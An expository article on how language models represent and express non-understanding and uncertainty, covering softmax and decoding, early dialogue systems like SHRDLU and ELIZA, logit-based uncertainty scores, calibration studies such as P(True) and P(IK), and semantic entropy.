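# Non-understanding and uncertainty in language models: what they can represent and what they can express

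## What would count as a language model signalling that it does not understand?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar chatbots all run on such models. When given a garbled or unanswerable question, these chatbots sometimes reply "I don't know" or ask for clarification, and sometimes answer fluently anyway. Older language-processing programs often failed more visibly. Many of them searched for known words and sentence patterns, and returned an error message or nothing when they found no match. A language model has no equivalent of this failed search. It produces "I don't know" by the same steps as any other sentence, so the words alone do not show what happened in the model before they appeared.

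### From a prompt to the next token

Neural networks work on numbers, so a program first cuts a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by a method called byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains it with the toy text "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, and the text shrinks to "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", which becomes e, leaving "ede". On English, the same procedure starts from roughly a hundred letters and signs and ends with tens of thousands of tokens, including most common words. The original letters stay in the vocabulary, so the model can still process a word that never occurred in the training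 text, as several shorter tokens.

The model next turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic that combine information from the whole prompt. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens and the logits were 5 for "Paris", 3 for "located" and 1 for "banana". A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The three powers are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so "Paris" gets 86.7%, "located" 11.7% and "banana" 1.6%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so logits of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same percentages.

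A small program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends the token to the prompt and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This loop, called decoding, continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text or the output reaches a length limit.

The probabilities come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, a training program runs the network over a huge collection of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a text predictor, which may well continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that pass some check. A chatbot's "I don't know" is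 a learned admission, written because these two rounds made those tokens likely after that prompt.

### Non-understanding, misunderstanding, uncertainty and refusal

People say that a chatbot "didn't get it" in at least four different situations. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, the programs that answer telephone calls and take bookings, distinguished two of them long before chatbots became common. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) studied RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms on a university campus. They define a non-understanding as a failure by the system to obtain any interpretation of what the caller said. This happened when a caller said "erase reservation", because RoomLine's grammar contained "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase".

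A misunderstanding is a wrong interpretation. For example, a caller says "Thursday morning", the speech recogniser outputs "Friday morning", and the system carries on with the wrong day. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze points out that the listener notices a non-understanding at once, whereas a misunderstanding may surface several turns later or never. Skantze also counts it as non-understanding when a listener finds more than one interpretation and has no way to choose between them. That seems right for chatbots too, since a hopelessly ambiguous request gives them nothing usable to act on.

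Uncertainty about an answer differs from non-understanding because it presupposes that the question made sense. SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about toy blocks on a simulated table, provides an example. In a sample dialogue in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973), the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, and SHRDLU replies, "I DON'T KNOW." Winograd comments that the question was sensible, but the scene contained no example and the program could not inspect its own code, which ultimately determined what it could do.

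The fourth situation is policy refusal. Someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and it declines because its developers trained it to treat such requests as harmful. The request may have been clear, and the training text may have contained the answer. Declining because of ignorance, ambiguity or missing information is abstention. "I can't help with that" fits both, so anyone who counts admissions of ignorance in transcripts has to separate the two by hand or by some rule.

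Any program that has misunderstood its input needs further evidence before it can report the problem, because it treats the wrong reading like any other interpretation. A program could more plausibly signal non-understanding or uncertainty, and earlier programs show what such a signal could look like.

### How earlier systems failed

Some systems have a reject state, a built-in condition in which they return an error, or nothing, instead of an ordinary output. The simplest case is a parser, a program that tries to derive a sentence from the rules of a grammar. A grammar might have two rules: a request is an action followed by the word "reservation", and an action is either "cancel" or "delete". The parser can derive "delete reservation", but given "erase reservation", it tries both actions, runs out of rules and returns no parse. The failure is definite because the parser has tried everything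 the grammar allows, but it shows only that the input is outside the grammar, which may cover much less than the language. "Erase reservation" is decent English, yet the parser would return the same result for a string of random letters.

SHRDLU had several reject states and reported them in different words. When the user typed "does a steeple", the program interrupted with 'I DON'T KNOW THE WORD "STEEPLE".' Because the message identified the unknown word, the user could define it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU could then answer that there were no steeples on the table and build one. When the user told it to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replied that it didn't understand which one the user meant. When the user asked how many things were "on top of" green cubes, it offered two readings, directly on the surface or anywhere above, and waited for the user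 to choose. It answered "I CAN'T" to a request to stack two pyramids only after trying and failing. When the user asked why it had dropped a block, which it had never done, it declined to explain "A NON-EXISTENT EVENT."

This impressive range depended on a very small world. Winograd confined the program to a tabletop so that it could have detailed knowledge of everything on it. Even there, the program sometimes guessed without reporting it. When a later question mentioned "the pyramid", it answered about the pyramid mentioned last. The dialogue is also Winograd's own demonstration, so it shows that the checks existed but not how often they caught real confusion.

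ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, dealt with failure differently. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described how the program scanned the user's sentence for keywords, matched the sentence against templates attached to the most important keyword, and rearranged the words into a reply. "You are very helpful" came back as "What makes you think I am very helpful". If the sentence contained no keyword, the program fell back on a compulsory script entry named NONE, which held what Weizenbaum called content-free remarks. The best-known script, DOCTOR, which imitates a psychotherapist, has four. One is "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY". The others are "PLEASE GO ON" and two questions, which ask what the user's remark brings to mind and whether the user has strong feelings about the subject. The program used all four in rotation, so when it drew on these remarks,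 it acknowledged a failure to understand only one time in four, at a point determined by the order of the list.

ELIZA also had a second fallback, which hid the failure better. It stored reworked versions of some of the user's earlier sentences and could use one when it found no keyword. At the end of the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Bullies," and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. This is probably the most perceptive-sounding line in the exchange, but "Bullies" matches no keyword in the printed script, and the reply is a stock template filled with something the user had typed near the start.

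Other lines in the script were also only loosely tied to the program's states. "I UNDERSTAND" is one of four stock replies to "yes". "I AM SORRY, I SPEAK ONLY ENGLISH" appears when the user types the word "Deutsch" or "Français", but a German sentence without one of the listed words would not trigger it.

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric setting with this in mind. When a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of boats. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program to study this habit of interpretation. Shrager cites an unpublished outline in which Weizenbaum wrote about people who feel understood when the other party has taken in only a fragment. The evidence for ELIZA's behaviour is no longer limited to the 1966 description. Lane, Hay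 and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, restored an original printout of the code, which lacks a few of the published features, and had it holding complete conversations again in December 2024.

ELIZA and SHRDLU each had an internal condition that marked failure. In ELIZA it was an empty list of keywords, and in SHRDLU it was a missing dictionary entry. SHRDLU printed a message that described the condition, while ELIZA usually printed a reply that hid it.

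In a spoken dialogue study of 8,278 caller turns from 46 participants, Bohus and Rudnicky counted 17.0% as non-understandings and 13.5% as misunderstandings. They note that a system detects a non-understanding by definition, because it gets no interpretation. But part of that 17.0% came from interpretations that the system, RoomLine, produced and then discarded because their confidence scores fell below a threshold. In the sessions that ran without a human helper, this raised the share of non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns, and about 40% of the discarded utterances had been interpreted correctly. The designers had a reason to accept the loss of some correct interpretations, because in a statistical model of which calls succeeded, a misunderstanding hurt a call's success 2.24 times as much as a non-understanding. Still, a score below a threshold is a weaker sign of non-understanding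 than a failed parse, because a threshold can reject good interpretations and let bad ones through, and someone has to decide where to set it.

Announcing a failure to understand may not always be the best response. When RoomLine only told callers that it might not have understood, it correctly understood their next turn 35.7% of the time. When it moved on to a different question, the figure was 64.4%. Skantze had eight people play the part of the system, reading the output of a speech recogniser that got about 42% of the words wrong. When they failed to understand, they mostly asked a question about the task instead of saying so, and the users felt that the operators had almost always understood them. These results come from finding a room for a caller and guiding a pedestrian to a building, tasks in which the next turn can repair an error. They carry over less well to someone who asks a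 chatbot one factual question and acts on the reply.

### Three questions about language models

Signalling non-understanding raises three questions for a language model. The first is whether the model contains any information about its own ignorance. In ELIZA, a programmer could find that information in the empty keyword list. A language model has no dictionary lookup that can fail, so any such information would have to be in its probabilities or internal vectors, where researchers have to look for it.

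Another question is whether the output conveys that information. ELIZA had it but mostly printed "PLEASE GO ON", which doesn't convey it. Conversely, a model might write "I'm not sure" as a stock phrase, without having any such information, just as ELIZA printed "I UNDERSTAND" without understanding.

The last question is whether anything guarantees the connection between the signal and the failure to understand. In SHRDLU, an unknown word interrupted the program as soon as it came up. This was a structural check, meaning a test whose outcome is enforced by how the system is built. When a language model has learned to say that it does not understand, whether it says so depends on which tokens training made likely.

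Researchers already work on the three questions separately. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes Hadas Orgad's measurements of models' internal states as they answer factual questions, Mor Geva's concern with how accurately models express uncertainty, and Subbarao Kambhampati's case for pairing models with outside programs that verify their answers. The answers to the three questions could well differ for the same model. A model's internal states might clearly show that it doesn't know something even though it never says so, or it might admit ignorance in every test its developers run with no guarantee that it will do so on the next prompt.

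## Can a transformer reject an input while it generates text?

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, has no step that can reject a prompt for making no sense. Every stage of decoding produces an ordinary result for any text that fits in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The programs that run transformers sometimes stop with an error, usually because of excessive length, a numerical failure or a conflict over the output format. All of these can also occur with a clear question.

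### From text to a chosen token

SHRDLU stopped at "steeple" because the word was not in its dictionary. A language model could in principle stop in the same way at its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Some earlier neural models came close to this. They had a vocabulary of whole words and replaced any word outside it with the same "unknown" token. The token marked the gap, but the network processed it like any other token.

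Most current tokenizers can encode any text. Computers store text in every script as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and a byte-level tokenizer has a token for each of the 256 values as well as longer tokens for frequent sequences. It splits "qwzx vlorp" into several short pieces, and does the same with a damaged file pasted into a chat window. Such text tends to need more tokens per word, but rare surnames do too, so a high token count doesn't reliably identify strange text.

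The network then computes a vector for each token, layer by layer, and uses the vector at the last position to score the next token. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) treats this calculation as a function from token sequences to last-position vectors. The function has a value for every sequence up to the length of the context window because it uses only additions, multiplications, exponentials, smooth activation functions and a few divisions. Of these, only division can be undefined, and only when the divisor is zero. Transformers divide by sums of exponentials, which are always positive, and by a measure of each vector's spread, to which designers add a small constant so that it cannot reach zero.

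The model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the last vector, h, with that token's output embedding, which is a learned vector. Any h therefore gives every token a logit. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so even if every token is a poor candidate, no probability is left for "none of these".

The sampler, the small program that picks the token, also always returns one. A greedy sampler takes the token with the highest probability, and there always is one. A random sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. In the example of the capital of France, "Paris" covers the interval from 0 to 0.867 and "located" covers 0.867 to 0.984, so a draw of 0.90 gives "located". The shares cover the whole interval, so every draw selects a token.

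### The end-of-text token

A transformer stops generating text when the sampler picks the end-of-text token, which has a logit and a probability like every other token in the vocabulary. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that this probability is the chance that a text which begins this way ends exactly here. It should be high after a complete answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, so an early stop or an empty reply is not by itself a sign that the model has rejected the input.

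In theory, a confusing prompt doesn't make a transformer run forever either. Some language models can, such as a toy model from Du and colleagues with two symbols, a and b. After an a, it writes another a with probability 70%, writes a b with 20% and ends with 10%. After a b, it can only write more b's, so two thirds of its texts never end. A model may run forever even if it has a positive chance of ending at every step. In another of their examples, a small network of an older type has a chance of 1/(e^t + 1) of ending at step t. This chance shrinks so fast that only about 70% of the texts end.

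Du and colleagues proved that a transformer's generation ends with probability one. They show that because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and a finite vocabulary, its vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The end-of-text probability at each step therefore cannot fall below some constant c greater than zero, so the chance that the model is still generating after n tokens is at most (1 − c)^n. If c were one in 10,000, that chance would be below 0.005% after 100,000 tokens.

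The proof requires that softmax gives every token a positive probability and that the sampler draws from the full distribution. A greedy sampler, which always picks the most likely token, can loop. If the toy model could also end after a b, with probability 10%, all its randomly sampled texts would end, but a greedy sampler would still write a's forever, because the most likely token after an a is another a. Operators therefore set a length limit as well. The theorem applies to every prompt, including random letters, so stopping is not evidence of whether the model had a usable interpretation.

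### The number that softmax removes

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^c, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The logits 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10 or −8, −9 and −10, namely 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The overall level of the logits doesn't show whether the candidates have weak support, strong support or no good option among them.

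In practice, programs remove the overall level of the logits even before computing the exponentials. They subtract the largest logit from all of them, which turns both 2, 1, 0 and 12, 11, 10 into 0, −1, −2. Without this step the calculation could overflow, because e^12 is about 162,755 and the largest number in a common 16-bit format is 65,504.

Softmax removes only the logits' common level. Anyone who has all the probabilities can take their logarithms and recover every difference between the logits. If the common level measured how well the candidates fit the prompt, a developer could build a reject state by returning an error whenever the level was too low.

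There is little reason to expect the overall level of the logits to indicate that a model rejects an input, because the usual training loss does not depend on that level. This loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It depends on the logits only through the probabilities, which stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. Subtracting the average output embedding from every output embedding causes such a shift, and *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) states as a proposition that this changes neither the probabilities nor the loss.

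*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) applied this subtraction after every training step in small models of 16 to 221 million parameters. The subtraction resets the average logit to zero for every prompt without changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the model's numbers). The models learned without trouble and tolerated high learning rates better than models without the correction. Evidently, a language model does not need its average logit to vary to predict text.

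*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) notes that adding the same vector u to every output embedding does not change the loss or the gradients, provided the model does not reuse those embeddings for its input. This adds u·h to every logit, which varies from prompt to prompt. Two models could therefore give identical probabilities on every prompt but rank the prompts in opposite orders by logit level.

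Some developers reduce this variation by adding a small penalty called z-loss during training. The penalty is 0.0001 times the squared logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. It is lowest when the sum equals one, so it pushes the sum towards one for every prompt. Developers use z-loss to prevent rounding errors, and Stollenwerk and colleagues list several recent model families that use it, including OLMo.

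### Logits as evidence

The overall level of a network's outputs can carry meaning if designers build the network for that purpose. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) does this for image classifiers. It replaces softmax with a function whose outputs are zero or positive, and treats each output as the amount of evidence for one class. With K classes and total evidence E, the uncertainty is K/(E + K). A classifier for the ten digits that finds no evidence has an uncertainty of 10/10, or 1. If it finds 40 units of evidence for "seven" and none for the other digits, the uncertainty is 10/50, or 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 is belief in "seven".

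The new output function also needed a new loss, part of which penalises evidence for wrong classes so that the total evidence shrinks towards zero on images the network cannot classify. Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten "1" step by step. An ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high probability both times. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. When they showed letters to networks trained on digits, the evidential network was also much less confident than the alternatives. Its accuracy on ordinary digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for the softmax network.

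They treat a prediction with zero evidence as the network declining to answer. This is close to a real reject state, but it is learned, because training determines which images get zero evidence. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) summarises later criticism that the method's uncertainty need not vanish even with unlimited training data, and that it depends heavily on settings the designer chooses. The method can still be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

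In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to existing language models without retraining them. They started from the problem that probabilities don't reliably show whether a model knows the answer. A low probability can mean that the model has no good answer or that it has several. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, the most likely first word of the name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. But when they asked about the future of the universe, an unsolved question, the top probability was very high, which they attribute to the model having learned only one hypothesis.

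Ma and colleagues separate the two cases with two scores. The aleatoric uncertainty score measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates, and represents uncertainty that lies in the question or the world. The epistemic uncertainty score measures how little evidence there is in total, and represents uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned. They calculate the epistemic score with a formula from evidential learning, using the K largest logits as the evidence. With K = 3, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5, while 12, 11 and 10 give 3/(33 + 3), or about 0.08. The epistemic score is much lower in the second case, even though the probabilities are identical.

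Training never gave the level of a language model's logits this meaning. Subtracting the average logit turns both sets into 1, 0, −1 and makes the two scores equal, without changing the model's predictions. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) makes a similar point about the training loss. A classifier can bring cross-entropy close to zero by keeping the correct logit at 0 and pushing the others towards minus infinity, or by keeping the others at 0 and pushing the correct one up. The total evidence stays bounded in the first case but grows without limit in the second.

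Ma and colleagues reply with a theorem, arguing that training with cross-entropy makes the total evidence strictly accumulate, so large logits reflect many similar training examples. The steps of their proof are correct, but the total covers only the top-scoring tokens. A training step raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability before the step, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 again, the first token correct and a step size of 1, the three changes are +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090, which add up to zero. The top two logits together gain 0.090 because their total leaves out the third logit, which loses 0.090.

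The theorem also assumes that the correct token is among the top ones. If the third token is correct, the changes are −0.665, −0.245 and +0.910, so the top two lose a total of 0.910. The changes always sum to zero over the whole vocabulary. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves that the gradients of the output embeddings also sum to zero at every step, so the average output embedding never changes under plain gradient descent.

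This undercuts the example that Ma and colleagues use to motivate their method. They compare a question that appears three times in training, with the answers a, b and c, with one that appears 3,000 times with the same three answers. They expect the logits to be much higher in the second case. But once a, b and c each have a probability near one third, another example with the answer a raises its logit by about two thirds of a step and lowers the logits of b and c by about one third each. Over many examples these changes mostly cancel. The extra examples can still push the logits of all other tokens further below those of a, b and c, but softmax preserves differences between logits.

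Instead of plain gradient descent, most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which divides each update by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this measure is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs, so the updates no longer cancel and the average embedding drifts. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links the same drift to growth in the average logit and adds that larger learning rates can amplify it. So the level does change during training, but because of token frequency and optimiser settings. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk gave all tokens the same divisor, the average embedding in their smallest model had a length of 0.11 instead of 2.14 after 20 billion tokens of training, and the model's predictions were slightly better.

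Ma and colleagues' method still works fairly well. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Across six Llama models, the method reached 70% to 80%, compared with 64% to 73% for entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread.

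The advantage is fragile, though. When a language model, rather than an automatic similarity score, judged which answers were correct, the lead over entropy ranged from 0.4 to 5.8 points. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the lead was 7.3 points when Ma and colleagues averaged over the 25 least reliable tokens in each answer, but only 0.3 points when they used all the tokens.

A likely explanation is that Ma and colleagues' score reflects how far the leading candidates stand above the rest of the vocabulary. The full list of probabilities also contains that information, but the highest probability and the entropy barely reflect it. Subtracting the average logit before computing the score would test this explanation. Ma and colleagues compared their method with probability, entropy and four methods based on repeated sampling, but not with this modified version.

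They concede that the method should fail on distilled models, which learn from another model's probabilities, and that most commercial models do not reveal their logits. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead trains a second model to reproduce the original model's responses and reads the second model's logits. The level of those logits is even less directly connected to the original model's ignorance, because it comes from an imitation.

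### Softmax on unfamiliar data

For images, softmax confidence does carry some information about whether an input is unlike the network's training data, although many researchers have concluded that it carries none. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) examines a standard test in which a network trained on one set of images, such as digits, also receives images from an unrelated set, such as clothing. In published results, softmax confidence separates the two sets with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, where 50% is chance. Methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 1 to 5 points.

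Their explanation is consistent with shift invariance because it concerns the spread of the logits, which affects the softmax probabilities, and not their overall level, which doesn't. A deep network learns to detect the features that distinguish its training classes. An unrelated image contains few of those features, or contains them in odd combinations, so the numbers in the last layer tend to be smaller and the logits closer together. For example, halving the logits 2, 1 and 0 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which changes the probabilities to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% and lowers the top candidate's by 16 points.

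Pearce and colleagues also measured where this fails. When they trained a network from scratch on each of five image sets, the average AUROC was 88.4%. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall to unfamiliar images that landed in regions where softmax is confident, and 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose last-layer vectors overlapped with those of familiar images. One network trained on clothing confused digits with ankle boots. A network first trained on a large general collection of images averaged 99.5% on five other sets.

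These results concern images from plainly unrelated collections. They do not cover calibration, the agreement between probabilities and how often answers are right. An even spread of probabilities is also harder to interpret in language. It is suspicious in a digit classifier, which should rarely have two correct answers, but a language model asked to name a president should produce one because many answers are correct, as the Llama 2 example showed.

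Even when the probabilities are informative, the decoding loop doesn't use them to reject an input. A sampler still picks a token when 50,000 tokens have nearly equal probabilities. To reject inputs when confidence is low, a developer has to add a separate threshold, as RoomLine's designers did.

### Errors that stop the program

Users do see error messages from language models, probably most often because a prompt is too long. A transformer can process a limited number of tokens, and the software around it either rejects a longer prompt or shortens it. This is a structural check, but it only counts tokens, so a line of random letters will pass.

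Numerical failures are rarer. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, and a value that grows too large becomes "infinity". Dividing infinity by infinity gives a special value called "not a number", which spreads through every later calculation that uses it. If it reaches the probabilities, the sampler can't draw a valid token, and many programs stop. An unusual prompt might cause this by producing unusually large values, but an ordinary prompt might also cause it if the hardware is faulty or the number format is too coarse.

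Most rounding problems cause no error message. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with eleven tokens, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with logits of 128. The token with the higher logit should have a probability of 14.2%. If the computer rounds 128.5 down to 128, that probability becomes 9.1%, and the program continues with the wrong probabilities.

Generation most resembles a failed parse when the required output format leaves the model no token to choose. Developers who need output in a strict form, such as a date or computer code, can use a grammar that blocks every token that would break the form. The program sets the logits of blocked tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. If a badly written grammar blocks the entire vocabulary, softmax has to divide zero by zero, and generation fails. But this grammar describes the output, not the input as a parser's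 grammar does. A date grammar will accept "14 March 1962" in reply to a question that makes no sense, and a faulty grammar will make generation fail even on a question that the model could have answered.

Errors also occur when servers run out of memory or connections drop. The program can report any of these errors without assessing whether the model has interpreted the prompt. Someone who sends gibberish of moderate length to a working model will get a fluent reply, an admission of confusion or more gibberish, but not an error message.

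### Different prompts leave different traces

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a transformer produces different vectors at the last position for any two different prompts. This holds even if the prompts differ by a single comma, and it also holds if one prompt makes sense and the other doesn't. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

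The proof relies on the network's operations being smooth, so that the distance between the vectors for any two different prompts is a smooth function of the model's parameters. This function is of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of parameter values. Some parameters give the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random parameters, which have zero probability of falling in the thin set, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not move them into it.

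The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but most language models learn with Adam. It also allows for exceptions. For instance, two tokens with the same embedding would be interchangeable, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers in a coarser format to save memory, can make different vectors identical. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They took 100,000 prompts from encyclopaedia articles, web pages and computer code and compared the vectors of every pair, about five billion comparisons per model. None matched. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a match. They also wrote a program that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions in a layer by trying tokens one at a time until the vector matches.

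In principle, the vector from which a transformer predicts its next token contains enough information to distinguish a garbled prompt from a clear one. This is a weak result, because a copy of the prompt would contain as much. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random parameters, so distinct vectors are not evidence that the model represents its own ignorance. Distinct vectors can also be too close for a practical detector to separate, as happened with the overlapping images that Pearce and colleagues studied. But if training happens to separate the vectors for questions the model can answer from the vectors for those it cannot, an outside program could detect the difference, even though the transformer has no reject state and its decoding loop never checks for that difference.

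## Do next-token probabilities show how uncertain a model is?

The easiest way to check how sure a language model is would be to read its next-token probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities from large models that have only been pretrained are surprisingly close to how often the models are right. Post-training usually weakens this match. Longer answers are also harder to judge, because a model can spread its probability over many phrasings of the same answer.

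### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers by probability, divide them into bins, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. A made-up example with 100 answers in five equal bins:

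| Average probability | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 5 |
| 50% | 9 of 20 | 45% | 5 |
| 65% | 12 of 20 | 60% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 of 20 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 17 of 20 | 85% | 10 |

The average gap is 7 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.07. This model is overconfident in every bin except the lowest.

A model's probabilities can have a low calibration error without helping anyone find its wrong answers. If a model assigns every answer a probability of 70% and gets 70% of them right, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 50%, the same as guessing.

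### Multiple choice, P(True) and P(IK)

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three models on question answering and found that their probabilities were not well calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found much better calibration with larger models and a different question format.

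"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the model answered with a letter. Because a letter is a single token, its probability is the probability of the whole answer. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, even on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

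However, choosing among listed options only requires a model to compare them with each other. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", which gave models a token for rejecting all the other answers. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt did not help.

For questions without listed options, the model wrote an answer and was then asked in a new prompt whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability it gave to (A) is called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about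 one of them also helped.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an estimate of the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, made before it proposes an answer. No ordinary token's probability gives this estimate, so Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network and trained it to produce one. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" to the training data and 10 copies labeled "I don't know".

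On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 86.4%. With the same trivia training, it reached 92.8% on arithmetic, but only 68.7% on writing Python functions and 60.6% on story completion. Training on all four tasks raised the story completion figure to 85.3%. Evidently, the model has to learn much of P(IK) for each type of question.

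P(IK) could also simply measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge, but the effect was small.

### Newer models

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated the multiple-choice test on open models released between mid-2024 and August 2025. Many of the post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever the question, so that probability was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), that pretrained models are well calibrated and post-training makes them less so.

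Results for models that write out their reasoning before answering differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one letter early and showed the same collapse. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options, kept their probabilities spread out, and were calibrated about as well as pretrained models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, but the developers have not published enough detail to test this.

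P(True) also did badly. Many models assigned their own answers a probability close to 100%, with no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right. Kadavath and colleagues got their encouraging results from pretrained models, and these results evidently don't carry over to most post-trained models.

### From the next word to the whole answer

Researchers like lettered options because in a longer answer, a token's probability is no longer the same as the answer's. Asked for the capital of France, a model might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". If each has a probability of one third, the distribution looks very uncertain, even though all three continuations name the same city. Conversely, a model with no information about when someone was born may still give high probability to each word of "She was born in", and spread its probability across many options only at the year.

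The probability of an exact text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. The answers that Müller and colleagues collected on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averaged 2,403 tokens. If every token in an answer of that length had a probability of 99.9%, the whole answer would have a probability of only 9%. Müller and colleagues tested a method that multiplies together a confidence score for each token, and its scores were close to zero for right and wrong answers alike.

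### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread over meanings instead of texts. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. For each pair of answers, use a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other.
3. Put two answers in the same group if the implication holds in both directions.
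4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get its share. If the model's probabilities are not available, count the answers instead.
5. Multiply each group's share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign.

The result is an entropy, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings.

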